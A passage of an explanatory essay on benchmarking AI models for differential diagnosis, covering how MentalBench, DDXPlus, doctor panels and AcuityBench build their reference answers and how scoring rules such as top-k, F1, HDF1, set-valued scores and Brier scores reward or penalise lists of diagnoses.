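| Clear chart | A doctor's summary that meets every criterion | 1 | 23 disorders × 5 = 115 | 1,725 |
| Patient narrative | The patient's own account, with some symptoms left out | 1 | 23 disorders × 10 = 230 | 3,450 |
| Ambiguous | The patient's own account, fitting two rival disorders | 2 | 87 pairs × 5 = 435 | 6,525 |
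| Resolved | The same, plus evidence that separates the rivals | 1 | 87 pairs × 2 answers × 5 = 870 | 13,050 |

Patient narratives give less information than clear charts. In the narratives, the researchers often cut the number of symptoms below what DSM-5 requires, but they kept the mandatory symptoms and the duration, since a depression without low mood or loss of interest would not look like depression. For both ambiguous and resolved cases, they started with the same kind of reduced profile and added the triggering condition. Only the resolved cases also contain evidence that distinguishes between the possible diagnoses.

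They then turned each seed into five patients by varying the form of the symptoms and assigning an age, gender, occupation and marital status. Three language models, from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, each wrote up every patient, making 15 cases per seed. The 24,750 cases therefore come from only 1,650 seeds, and the ambiguous ones from 435, so the benchmark contains far fewer separate clinical problems than its size suggests. A model that misreads one seed may get all 15 of its cases wrong.

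When language models write the test cases, a model might score higher on cases in its own prose. The researchers compared the scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B on cases from each of the three writers. No model's accuracy varied by more than 1.6 percentage points between writers, so this does not seem to be a serious problem.

Each case has four options. In ambiguous and resolved cases, two are the rival diagnoses, one is a disorder that shares a few individual symptoms with the target, and one shares none. For clear charts and narratives, the wrong options are the disorders most similar to the right one, excluding any that a psychiatrist judged might also fit. For example, bipolar I disorder never appears as a wrong option when the answer is bipolar II disorder, the form with hypomania but not full mania.

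### Building one pair by hand

The published seed for major depressive disorder against bipolar I disorder has low mood, a change in how fast the patient moves, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, and thoughts of death, all over five months. The triggering condition is "Presence of Manic Symptoms". An ambiguous case made from that seed might go like this (the patient, a 41-year-old delivery driver, is invented for illustration):

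> I've been low more or less every day for about five months. I move so slowly that I finish my round two hours late. I've let my family down, and some nights I think it would be simpler not to wake up. Sometimes my head races and I can't stop talking, and my wife tells me to slow down.

The options are persistent depressive disorder, major depressive disorder, bipolar I disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. Persistent depressive disorder requires two years of low mood, and body dysmorphic disorder is a preoccupation with a flaw in one's appearance, so neither fits. Major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder both fit, because the driver does not say how long the racing spells last, whether he still needs sleep during them, or whether he has ever had a worse one. The reference list therefore includes both.

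To turn this into a resolved case whose answer is major depressive disorder, we can add two sentences:

> Those spells are over in an hour or two, and I'm as tired as ever afterwards. I've never had a longer one.

A different addition makes the answer bipolar I disorder:

> Three years ago one lasted two weeks. I felt on top of the world, slept two hours a night without getting tired, spent our savings on a second van and ended up in hospital.

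Under DSM-5, a manic episode must last at least a week unless the patient is hospitalized. The first addition rules out a manic episode, while the second describes one. The rest of the text stays the same, so a model that gives the same answer to all three versions is not using the evidence that matters. MentalBench's comparison is slightly less controlled. Its ambiguous and resolved cases share their underlying symptoms, but a language model writes each text separately, so the wording changes along with the evidence.

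The case also shows that the answer "two" depends on the options offered. The driver's spells might be hypomania, which needs to last only four days, so bipolar II disorder is also possible, but it isn't one of the options. The researchers built every ambiguous case in MentalBench around a pair of diagnoses, so the reference list has two entries and no case has three right answers.

The seed also mentions only four depressive symptoms, but a depressive episode needs five. The researchers assume that the patient has others and left them out, as patients usually do. A strict reader of DSM-5 could object that the text never establishes major depressive disorder, even in the resolved version. The resolved cases also test whether a model can fill in missing symptoms, as well as whether it can apply the discriminating rule. Comparing ambiguous and resolved cases is still fair, because both leave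 out the same symptoms.

I worry more about the wording of the question. In the main prompt, the researchers asked the model to determine whether "a single diagnosis or multiple diagnoses are correct". The two disorders exclude each other, so a model that takes this as a question about what the driver has could sensibly choose one. The researchers also asked which diagnoses are "consistent with the patient's presentation", which is much closer to what the reference list means, but only in a side analysis.

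### Do the finished cases match their answers?

The psychiatrist and the psychologist rated 220 of the cases on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average scores were above 4.8 for natural language and clinical realism. For diagnostic validity, meaning how well a case supports its reference answer, their averages were 4.70 and 4.36. Ambiguous cases scored lowest, at 4.20 and 4.02.

Those lower scores are partly a result of the scale. A case earned a 5 only if it supported the answer "without ambiguity", and a 4 if a reader could still interpret it as another disorder, so a well-made ambiguous case should get a 4 rather than a 5. Some ambiguous cases got a 3, which meant they were closer to another disorder. The researchers still count these as valid because the intended diagnosis remains possible. But an average of about 4 could come from cases that all leave two diagnoses open, or from a mixture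 of cases that lean too far toward one diagnosis or the other.

The two experts had also helped build the graph, and they could see the intended answer while rating. It would be more convincing to give the cases to psychiatrists who had not seen the answers and ask which of the four options they would keep.

The examples in the paper suggest that such a check would find problems. In one of the three ambiguous cases presented as representative, a man believes that a colleague is sending him secret signs of love and feels insects crawling under his skin. The reference list is schizophrenia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and the triggering condition is a traumatic event, but the man never mentions one. Post-traumatic stress disorder requires a trauma by definition, so a careful model would rule it out and lose the point. In another case, a restaurant owner's worries shift between deliveries,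 money and his wife's health. That reads like generalized anxiety disorder, and little in it suggests the other listed answer, obsessive–compulsive disorder.

In the remaining example, a nurse has lost all hope, smells something rotting that nobody else can smell, and believes she has a special power to heal. These symptoms fit both schizophrenia and depression with psychotic features, so the ambiguous version works well. But in the resolved version, where the benchmark's answer is schizophrenia, they all began about two months ago. DSM-5 requires six months of illness for schizophrenia and has a separate diagnosis for shorter cases, schizophreniform disorder, which is not among the 23.

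Three examples are too few to show how common these faults are among the 6,525 ambiguous cases. If they are common, some of the errors counted against models are actually errors in the benchmark. The printed graph also suggests that the benchmark contains mistakes, because its description of "generalized worry", a symptom of anxiety, is a copied description of suicidal thoughts.

The researchers list other limits. The cases are synthetic, all in English, and leave out much of what makes real patients difficult, such as several disorders at once, cultural differences and changes over the years. A model cannot ask the patient anything, and only its final choice is scored, so a right answer reached for a bad reason still counts. The researchers say that a good score is not evidence that a model is ready for use in a clinic.

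Rules can produce cases that show the same patient with and without the decisive fact, a contrast that real records almost never offer. The design is good for that purpose, provided the text contains what the seed specifies.

### Taking the list from a simulator

An older approach uses a program to produce the differential. DDXPlus, a dataset from 2022, contains about 1.3 million simulated patients, each with one of 49 diseases. For every patient, it gives the disease that produced the symptoms and a ranked list of plausible diseases with their probabilities. A commercial rule-based diagnostic system generated these lists.

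This allows longer lists than MentalBench's pairs and distinguishes a strong alternative from a remote one. The simulated disease is also known for certain, because the program chose it. But the ranking is only as good as the program's medical knowledge. If the system overestimates how often a disease causes a cough, the disease will appear too high on thousands of lists, and a model with a better estimate will lose marks for it. The early version of Pathfinder, which wrongly treated microscopic features as independent, would have produced reference lists with this kind of error. A model's score measures its agreement with the simulator, so somebody has to show separately that the simulator is medically accurate.

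### Waiting for the final diagnosis

Cases from real patients avoid that problem. A biopsy, an operation or years of follow-up often settles the diagnosis, which a benchmark can then use as its answer. This is usually the most objective reference available for what disease the patient had, but it doesn't establish which diagnoses were reasonable at an earlier visit, when less was known.

If 100 patients had the same evidence as the woman from the clinic, each would have a 56 per cent chance of bipolar disorder. Years later, about 56 would turn out to have it and 44 would turn out to have major depressive disorder. The right response at the first visit would be the same for all 100, because nothing distinguished them then. A benchmark that uses the final diagnosis would still mark "bipolar disorder" right for 56 of them and wrong for 44. If it accepted any list containing the final diagnosis,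 a doctor who named both disorders would be right for all 100, but so would a doctor who added ten absurd ones, because the final diagnosis can't show that the extra ten were absurd.

The same problem arises with the patient from the first section whose presumed pneumonia turned out to be a rare cancer. If a benchmark accepts only the cancer as correct, it marks "pneumonia" wrong even on the first day, when pneumonia was the better guess. A model that always guesses rare cancers would score well on such cases, which are common in published collections because surprising cases are more likely to be published.

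Final diagnoses are more informative across many patients. If a model assigns a disease a probability of 56 per cent in many patients, and about 56 per cent of them turn out to have it, the model's probabilities were accurate as a group. This test of calibration needs no reference list, but it cannot show which diagnoses belonged on the list for any one patient. In psychiatry, the later diagnosis is also open to doubt because it rests on another interview.

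### Asking several doctors

If the question is what the evidence supports today, doctors who have only that evidence are the natural people to ask. But doctors disagree, and benchmarks usually remove the disagreement by taking a vote.

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, examined what such a vote throws away. They used photographs of skin problems in which a program had to identify one of 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had looked at each case, and each had written a ranked differential in which ties were allowed. In one of the harder cases, six dermatologists gave these lists:

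| Dermatologist | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pyogenic granuloma | haemangioma | melanoma |
| 2 | angiokeratoma | atypical naevus | |
| 3 | haemangioma | melanocytic naevus, melanoma, bruising | |
| 4 | haemangioma, melanoma, skin tag | | |
| 5 | melanoma | | |
| 6 | haemangioma | melanoma | melanocytic naevus |

The usual way of combining such lists gives a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, then divides its points by the total for all conditions. If tied conditions each get the full points for their place, haemangioma gets 30 per cent of the weight and melanoma 29. An ordinary benchmark would then record haemangioma as the right answer and discard the rest. Five of the six dermatologists had listed melanoma, a cancer that can kill, while four had listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels.

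Stutz and colleagues keep the uncertainty by asking which sets of weights could have produced the lists that the doctors wrote. One of their two methods, the Plackett–Luce model, treats a list as a series of draws. A doctor picks the first condition with a probability equal to its weight λ, then picks the second from those that remain:

$$P(\text{first} = a,\ \text{second} = b) = \lambda_a \times \frac{\lambda_b}{1 - \lambda_a}$$

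If haemangioma had a weight of 0.5 and melanoma 0.3, a doctor would write "haemangioma, melanoma" with a probability of 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.30, and the reverse with a probability of 0.3 × 0.5/0.7, or about 0.21. Working backwards from the actual lists, a computer draws 1,000 sets of weights that could plausibly lie behind them. In some, haemangioma comes first, and in others melanoma does. The certainty of the reference answer is the share of draws in which the most frequent winner comes first:

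$$\text{certainty} = \max_y \; \frac{\text{draws in which condition } y \text{ has the largest weight}}{\text{all draws}}$$

They then score a program against every draw and average the results. Suppose program A names atypical naevus, haemangioma and melanocytic naevus as its top three, and program B names haemangioma, melanocytic naevus and melanoma. Both are right if the single correct answer is haemangioma. But program A's three include the leading condition in 70 per cent of the draws, while program B's include it in all of them. Program A therefore gets a lower score under the new method because it omits melanoma. With their other method, which scatters the weights at random around the original points, the figures are 52 and 99 per cent.

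The certainty was well below 100 per cent for at least a quarter of all test cases. A program's top-three accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which draw counted as the truth. When the researchers required a program's top two or three conditions to match the doctors' exactly, scores fell sharply and the order of the four programs changed. So a developer who picks a program by its ordinary accuracy may pick the wrong one for differential diagnosis. The programs were image classifiers from several years ago, but the argument applies to any system that a benchmark marks against a vote.

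Both methods have a setting for how much the evaluator trusts the doctors, and the results depend on it. High trust makes the reference answer look more certain. Stutz and colleagues do not think there is a correct value, so they report results over a range. Program A's figure is 70 per cent with one method and 52 per cent with the other, which gives an idea of how much such choices matter.

Some disagreement between doctors comes from mistakes, inexperience or unclear instructions, and more or better doctors would reduce it. Some comes from the evidence itself, as when a photograph cannot show whether a dark spot is cancer. With enough dermatologists, an evaluator could learn that the weights are almost exactly 30 and 29 per cent, but the diagnosis would still be open. In an informal exercise, two dermatologists reviewed the most uncertain cases with the researchers and attributed most of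 the disagreement to missing information and inconclusive images, and only a few cases to errors. If this holds more widely, voting removes mostly real ambiguity from medical benchmarks, and very little noise.

Using the majority's diagnosis as the right answer can also hide expertise. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. Suppose doctors split 56 to 44 between two diagnoses. Another doctor from the same group will match the majority 56 per cent of the time, and a coin flip will match it 50 per cent. On a benchmark full of such cases, an excellent diagnostician will get a mediocre score, and a model that scores far above the doctors has probably learned the panel's habits.

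Keeping the doctors' lists separate avoids much of this, but not all public datasets allow it. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models* used a collection of patients' own skin photographs in which three dermatologists had each listed one to three diagnoses.

The public release did not keep those lists apart, so this 2026 comparison of AI models with dermatologists had to reconstruct them. It could use 78 of the 318 cases that all three dermatologists could grade. These 78 were harder than average, with more diagnoses per case and lower confidence.

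### Sorting cases by how much doctors disagree

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) uses disagreement to separate cases that have one right answer from those that do not. The benchmark tests judgments of urgency rather than diagnosis. A model reads a patient's message or a short case description and decides whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Sorting cases by disagreement would work equally well for lists of diseases.

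Twenty emergency physicians labelled the cases that did not already have a usable label, with five working independently on each case. Each label was to reflect what the physician would advise "given only the information provided", which addressed the hindsight problem. A physician who found two neighbouring levels equally reasonable could choose both.

Linzmayer and colleagues then measured disagreement on each case by squaring the number of levels between each pair of physicians' answers and averaging the results. A physician who chose two levels counted as agreeing with either. They classed a case as ambiguous if its average was above 0.75, which was true of 217 of the 667 cases, or about a third. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.545 across all the cases, 0.041 in the ambiguous group and 0.863 in the other 450. Much of the difference between the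 two groups comes from having sorted the cases by agreement.

The cut-off for ambiguity is stricter than it looks. Suppose three physicians say "within 24 to 48 hours" and two say "emergency department now". Six of the ten pairs differ by one level, so the average difference is 0.6 and the case counts as consensus. The only right answer is then "within 24 to 48 hours", although two of the five physicians would have sent the patient to hospital immediately. A case becomes ambiguous only when some physicians are at least two levels apart, because five physicians split between neighbouring levels can't average more than 0.6. The benchmark's clear cases therefore include some that a physician making a differential diagnosis would consider open.

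For the ambiguous cases, the reference is the spread of the physicians' answers. If, of five physicians, one says "within weeks", two say "24 to 48 hours", one says "emergency" and one chooses both of the last two, that physician's vote is split and the reference is 20 per cent for weeks, 50 for 24 to 48 hours and 30 for emergency. The researchers asked each of 12 models the same question five times, and no model's spread of answers came close to the physicians'. Even when the researchers pooled the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than half fell on a single level in 91.2 per cent of the ambiguous cases, whereas the physicians' answers were about that concentrated in only 8.3 per cent.

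The models' answers probably are too uniform, but this comparison exaggerates the gap between models and physicians. The researchers picked these cases because the physicians disagreed on them, so the physicians were bound to look uncertain. A new panel would probably agree somewhat more often. Asking a model the same question five times is also an indirect way to measure its uncertainty, because a model that assigns one level a 60 per cent probability may give that level every time.

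Another part of the study shows why a panel's disagreement can be hard to interpret. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' conflicting ratings and asked it to explain the disagreement and choose a level. An emergency physician from outside the panel then reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases. The physician agreed with GPT-5.4's choice in 10 cases and with the panel's middle rating in only 6, but rated the model's explanation at least 4 out of 5 every time. In one case, a patient had pupils of unequal size after a blow to the head. The physician and GPT-5.4 both identified the question as whether the difference was new or had always been there, but the physician would have sent the patient to the emergency department, while GPT-5.4 chose staying at home.

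They agreed about what was unknown but disagreed about how much risk to accept, which is the treatment threshold from the first section. Similarly, two doctors writing a differential may both give a dangerous disease a 2 per cent chance, yet one will list it and the other will leave it out. A panel meant to show which diseases the evidence leaves open should therefore give a probability for each disease, or at least agree beforehand on how likely a disease must be to stay on the list.

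## How should a list of diagnoses be scored?

A benchmark with a reference list still needs a rule for scoring each answer, and a model can score well under one rule and badly under another. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 language models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The models averaged 43.6 per cent on the benchmark's score for differential reasoning, the lowest of its three components. The researchers also graded the written reasoning of 17 of these models with R-IDEA, a rubric for clinical reasoning, and those models earned 89.0 per cent of the available marks for differential diagnosis. Both scores may be fair, since one covers the answer and the other the reasoning behind it, but either one alone would give a very partial picture.

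An example shows how the common scoring rules differ. Suppose the woman from the clinic gives an account that fits both major depressive disorder and bipolar II disorder, so the reference list contains those two. Answer A lists only major depressive disorder. Answer B lists both. Answer C lists both and adds adjustment disorder (an excessive reaction to a stressful event), which the evidence rules out.

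### Is the right disease on the list?

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's first diagnosis is right. Top-*k* accuracy is the share in which any of its first *k* diagnoses is right. Answers A, B and C all get full marks under either rule, because each begins with major depressive disorder.

Top-1 accuracy counts only the first diagnosis on a list, so a model gains nothing by adding an alternative, however plausible. Top-*k* accuracy favours longer lists, up to *k* diseases, because adding a disease can raise the score but never lower it. If a patient has one of four diseases, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, naming only the most likely one is right 50 per cent of the time, naming the top two is right 80 per cent of the time, and naming all four is always right. Under top-5 accuracy, a model therefore does best by always listing five diseases, even when a biopsy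 has confirmed one.

*H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a 21-year-old daycare worker with a fever, a sore throat and a blocked nose, whose final diagnosis was an upper respiratory infection. The small model Gemma3-4B listed viral meningitis, sinusitis, acute pharyngitis, COVID-19 and cellulitis (a skin infection). The grading model counted pharyngitis as a match, so Gemma got the same top-5 score as Claude Sonnet 4, which had listed upper respiratory infection and four other respiratory illnesses.

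Top-*k* accuracy makes sense when a doctor will look at a fixed number of suggestions and can easily ignore the bad ones. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) uses it to score a model's main diagnosis and four alternatives together. It also records the rank of the correct diagnosis, which at least distinguishes a correct first choice from a correct fifth.

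### Comparing the whole list

Exact match gives a point only when the answer contains every diagnosis on the reference list and no others. Precision and recall give partial credit, and F1 combines them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right diagnoses named}}{\text{all diagnoses named}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{right diagnoses named}}{\text{diagnoses on the reference list}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

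| Answer | Exact match | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: major depressive disorder | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B: major depressive disorder, bipolar II | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: both, plus adjustment disorder | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Exact match is strict about how many diagnoses to keep, which is the judgement at issue here, but it gives A and C the same zero as an absurd answer. *MentalBench*, which uses exact match for its main results, therefore also sorts the errors. An answer that contains the whole reference list and something extra counts as over-diagnosis, or over-inclusion. One that contains only part of the list counts as under-diagnosis, or under-inclusion. Some answers, such as "Major depressive disorder or adjustment disorder", both leave out a right diagnosis and add a wrong one.

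Recall alone rewards long lists, as top-*k* accuracy does, and precision alone rewards short, safe ones. F1 is low if either is low. It ranks C above A because leaving out bipolar II lowers the score more than adding adjustment disorder does. Many psychiatrists might agree with that order, but it comes only from the arithmetic, which doesn't include how either mistake would affect the patient. If the case had four options and a model named them all, its precision would be 0.5 and its F1 would be 0.67, so it would tie with A, which settled too early, even though it had ruled out nothing.

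### Credit for near misses

All these rules score a wrong diagnosis the same whether it is close or far off. If a patient has influenza, "viral upper respiratory infection" earns no more than "migraine". Lim and colleagues give partial credit using the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which arranges diseases in a tree. Its chapters, such as diseases of the respiratory system, divide into sections, categories and subcategories.

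Their method adds to each list every branch above each disease, up to the chapter, and compares the enlarged lists. For each patient,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{entries on both enlarged lists}}{\text{entries on the enlarged answer}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{entries on both enlarged lists}}{\text{entries on the enlarged reference list}}$$

Lim and colleagues average each of these over all patients and combine the two averages with the F1 formula. They call the result HDF1.

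Models write diagnoses in their own words, so Lim and colleagues converted 4,905 distinct phrases into ICD-10 codes. A search program proposed 15 codes for each phrase, and GPT-4o chose one. On 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand, GPT-4o chose the clinicians' code 93.1 per cent of the time. Lim and colleagues say the wrong codes were all correct one level up the ICD-10 hierarchy, but their list of errors includes "transient fatigue" coded as heat fatigue, which is in a different ICD-10 chapter.

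Lim and colleagues then tested 22 models on 730 simulated patients from DDXPlus, asking for five diagnoses for each. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both top-5 accuracy (83.9 per cent) and HDF1 (0.367). When the models were ranked by HDF1 instead of top-5 accuracy, MediPhi, a small model trained for medicine, rose from 20th place to 2nd, while the much larger Qwen3-235B fell ten places. All the models scored about 60 per cent at the level of chapters, which are broad areas of disease, but only 10 to 20 per cent at the level of subcategories, which are specific diseases. The researchers conclude that ordinary accuracy underrates specialised models, which often get the general area right but miss the exact disease.

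The comparison does not really establish this, because the two metrics differ in two ways. Top-5 accuracy checks only for the final diagnosis, while HDF1 compares the answer with the simulator's whole list of plausible diseases and also gives credit for near misses. The main example is a 48-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis whose final diagnosis was bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways. GPT-4o named it and MediPhi did not, yet MediPhi's HDF1 was 0.57 and GPT-4o's only 0.21. MediPhi had named three of the five diseases on the reference list (bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer), and GPT-4o had named one. Ordinary F1, which gives no credit for near misses, would have been 0.60 for MediPhi and 0.20 for GPT-4o, so almost the whole gap in this case comes from comparing full lists.

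The HDF1 scores were also very close, with only 0.034 between 2nd place and 20th, so a small change in the scoring rule could change a model's rank considerably. A wrong diagnosis lowers the score more if its code is deeper in the tree. GPT-4o's "pulmonary haemorrhage" added five unmatched entries to its enlarged list, while "pulmonary embolism" added three, a difference unrelated to how bad either suggestion was.

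A more basic problem for differential diagnosis is that diseases can be close in the ICD but need different treatment. Major depressive disorder and bipolar disorder are in the same section, mood disorders, while adjustment disorder is in another. With the tree cut off at the level of categories, answer A scores 0.86 and answer C scores 0.80, the reverse of their order under ordinary F1. An answer that named only persistent depressive disorder, which isn't on the reference list, would score 0.57. The rule gives the smallest penalty for confusing diseases that look alike, which is the mistake a test of this kind should catch. The same caution applies to *MTDiag* (2026), a dataset of diagnostic conversations that uses ICD-10 codes to measure how severe an error is.

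How specific an answer has to be can affect its score even without a tree. In the blood-cancer cases, Braitsch and colleagues found that the share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 48.7 per cent in the first round of a case to 41.6 per cent in the last, but the share of fully wrong ones also fell, from 17.0 to 11.6 per cent. By the last round, the reference answer included details such as the genetic subtype and the risk group, so "acute myeloid leukaemia" was only partly right. If the answer had needed to name only the broad disease, the models' scores would probably have improved between the first and last rounds.

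### Paying less for a longer list

When only one disease can be true, an evaluator can give a list credit for containing it and reduce the credit as the list grows. The simplest version gives 1/*s* of a point to a list of *s* diseases that includes the true one. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) illustrates a flaw in this score with two imaginary doctors who must say whether a patient is healthy or ill. "Doctor random" guesses, while "doctor vacuous" always gives both answers and so admits to knowing nothing. Doctor random is wrong half the time, so a hospital manager who dislikes risk should prefer doctor vacuous, but both doctors average half a point.

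Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, put such rules in a general form. If *g*(*s*) is the credit for a list of *s* diseases that contains the true one, the list's expected score is

$$g(s) \times (p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_s)$$

where the *p*'s are the probabilities of the diseases on it. With *g*(*s*) = 1/*s*, this is just the average of those probabilities. An average can't be higher than its highest member, so no longer list ever beats naming the single most probable disease. Mortier and colleagues therefore want the credit for every longer list to be above 1/*s*, while still falling as the list grows.

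Two common scoring rules, u65 and u80, give 0.65 and 0.8 of a point, respectively, to a list of two diagnoses that includes the correct one. The table shows the expected score for listing the one, two, three or four most probable diseases when the four have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Rule | One | Two | Three | Four | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit at any length | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 4 |
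| 1/*s* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 |
| F1, which here is 2/(1 + *s*) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2 |
| u65 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 2 |
| u80 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 2 |

If only two diseases are possible, naming both gives a higher expected score under u65 when the likelier one has a probability below 65 per cent, and under u80 when it is below 80 per cent. The woman from the clinic has a 56 per cent probability of bipolar disorder, so the list should include both diagnoses under either rule.

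Someone still has to decide how much a second diagnosis on the list is worth. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes two procedures for learning this from the people who will use the system. Another option is to report correctness and length separately, as *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does for prediction sets. Discounted scores also treat all errors as equally serious, which *Credal Model Averaging* describes as an unsolved problem. Twelve years later, *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) reports that there is still no known way to extend these scores to other reward schemes while keeping their desirable properties and making the best list quick to compute.

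### Asking for probabilities

A list does not say whether its second disease has a probability of 44 per cent or 4. An evaluator can ask for the probabilities themselves, and meteorologists worked out long ago how to mark them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters were tempted to issue whatever forecast would score well, whether or not they believed it. Brier's remedy was to add up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. If a model gives disease *j* a probability of $q_j$, and $o_j$ is 1 for the disease the patient has and 0 for the others, then

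$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_j (q_j - o_j)^2$$

A perfect answer scores 0, and complete certainty about the wrong disease scores 2.

Return to the four diseases with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A model that states exactly these scores 0.36 if the first disease is true, 0.76 if the second is, and 1.16 if either of the others is. Its expected score is

$$0.5 \times 0.36 + 0.3 \times 0.76 + 0.2 \times 1.16 = 0.64$$

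A model that puts everything on the first disease scores 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so its expected score is 1.0, which is worse. No other set of probabilities beats 0.64 either. If the true probabilities are $p_j$, the expected score splits into two parts:

$$\text{expected score} = \Big(1 - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + \sum_j (q_j - p_j)^2$$

The first part is the uncertainty in the case itself, which the model's answer can't change. The second is the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which is zero only when they match. For the model that puts all its probability on the first disease, the second part is 0.36, the difference between 0.64 and 1.0.

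Some plausible rules lack this property. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that a score equal to the probability placed on the true outcome encourages exaggeration. In the example, honest probabilities would earn 0.36 on average, while complete certainty about the first disease would earn 0.5. Top-1 accuracy doesn't penalize honest probabilities, but it doesn't require them either, because any probabilities that put the same disease first get the same score.

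The logarithmic score also rewards honesty. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so lower is better. The score is 2.3 if that probability was 10 per cent, 4.6 if it was 1 per cent, and infinite if it was zero. One error of this last kind makes the average for a whole benchmark infinite, which may be too harsh.

The two scores also give different weight to different decisions. Gneiting and Raftery explain that, for a yes-or-no question, a proper score amounts to a weighted average over all the thresholds at which somebody might act. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so a threshold of 1 per cent gets about 25 times the weight of one at 50 per cent. The logarithmic score therefore suits diseases such as aortic dissection, where the difference between 0.1 and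 2 per cent can determine whether a doctor orders a scan.

Scores from different sets of patients are hard to compare. An honest model's expected score is 0.64 in the example above, but it would be almost 0 for a patient with an obvious diagnosis. A benchmark therefore needs a baseline from the same cases. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Always stating a 30 per cent chance of rain would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Gneiting and Raftery warn that dividing a score by such a baseline generally means it no longer rewards honesty. The score also requires the probabilities to add up to 1, which they may not do when a patient can have several diseases. In that case, an evaluator can score each disease as a separate yes-or-no question.

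### Misses that could kill

Suppose the reference list for a man with chest pain is a pulled muscle, acid reflux and aortic dissection. An answer that leaves out any one of them has a recall of 0.67. If dissection counts ten times as much as each of the others, leaving it out gives a weighted recall of 0.17, while leaving out the pulled muscle gives 0.92.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), which tests AI systems on real emergency visits for chest pain, uses a stricter rule. A grading model marks each answer from 1 to 5. Naming the right cause first earns a 4 or 5, and listing it only as a secondary diagnosis earns a 3. Omitting any time-critical diagnosis on the reference list earns a 1. On 400 answers from one system, the grader's marks correlated with a physician's at 0.74. The grader was better at finding the dangerous failures. In comparisons between a time-critical case that the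 physician had marked 1 or 2 and some other case, it gave the dangerous one the lower mark about 91 per cent of the time.

The reference list in that benchmark covers the whole hospital admission, so a system may lose marks for missing something nobody could have recognised on arrival. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its lowest mark for missing a dangerous disease only if the evidence for it was available at the time. It also says a defensible list should not lose marks solely because the eventual diagnosis wasn't listed first.

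Heavily penalizing dangerous misses encourages models to add aortic dissection, pulmonary embolism and heart attack to every list. *Green Shielding* (2026) partly guards against this. It separately identifies the plausible, highly likely and safety-critical diagnoses for each patient, and counts a severe disease as safety-critical only if it is plausible for that patient. It also reports the share of a model's diagnoses that the patient's account supports, which falls when the model adds dangerous diseases regardless of that account.

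An average score can hide rare but serious failures. The main score in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) weights the diagnosis, the reasoning and patient safety at 30 per cent each, and the differential at 10 per cent. A model could therefore write a worthless differential and directly lose only a tenth of the marks. Any single composite score has this drawback, including the PrIME-LLM score for a whole clinical work-up. The inpatient study also reports the share of cases with a severe safety risk, which was 11 per cent or less for its six best models.

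### Does the model read the evidence, or just prefer short answers?

A benchmark might have equal numbers of ambiguous cases, which have two correct diagnoses, and resolved cases, which have one. A model that always names both candidate diagnoses gets an F1 of 1 on the ambiguous cases and 0.67 on the resolved ones. A model that always names one correct diagnosis gets 0.67 on the ambiguous cases and 1 on the resolved ones. Both average 0.83 on F1 and 50 per cent on exact match, although neither adjusts the number of diagnoses it gives to the evidence.

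Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the ability to tell cases apart from a general leaning. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies it to models' answers to trivia questions, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to whether a model should act at all. For differential diagnosis, the hit rate *H* can be the share of ambiguous cases in which a model keeps both diseases. The false-alarm rate *FA* is then the share of resolved cases in which it keeps both even though the evidence has ruled one out. The theory combines them into two numbers:

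$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(FA)\big)$$

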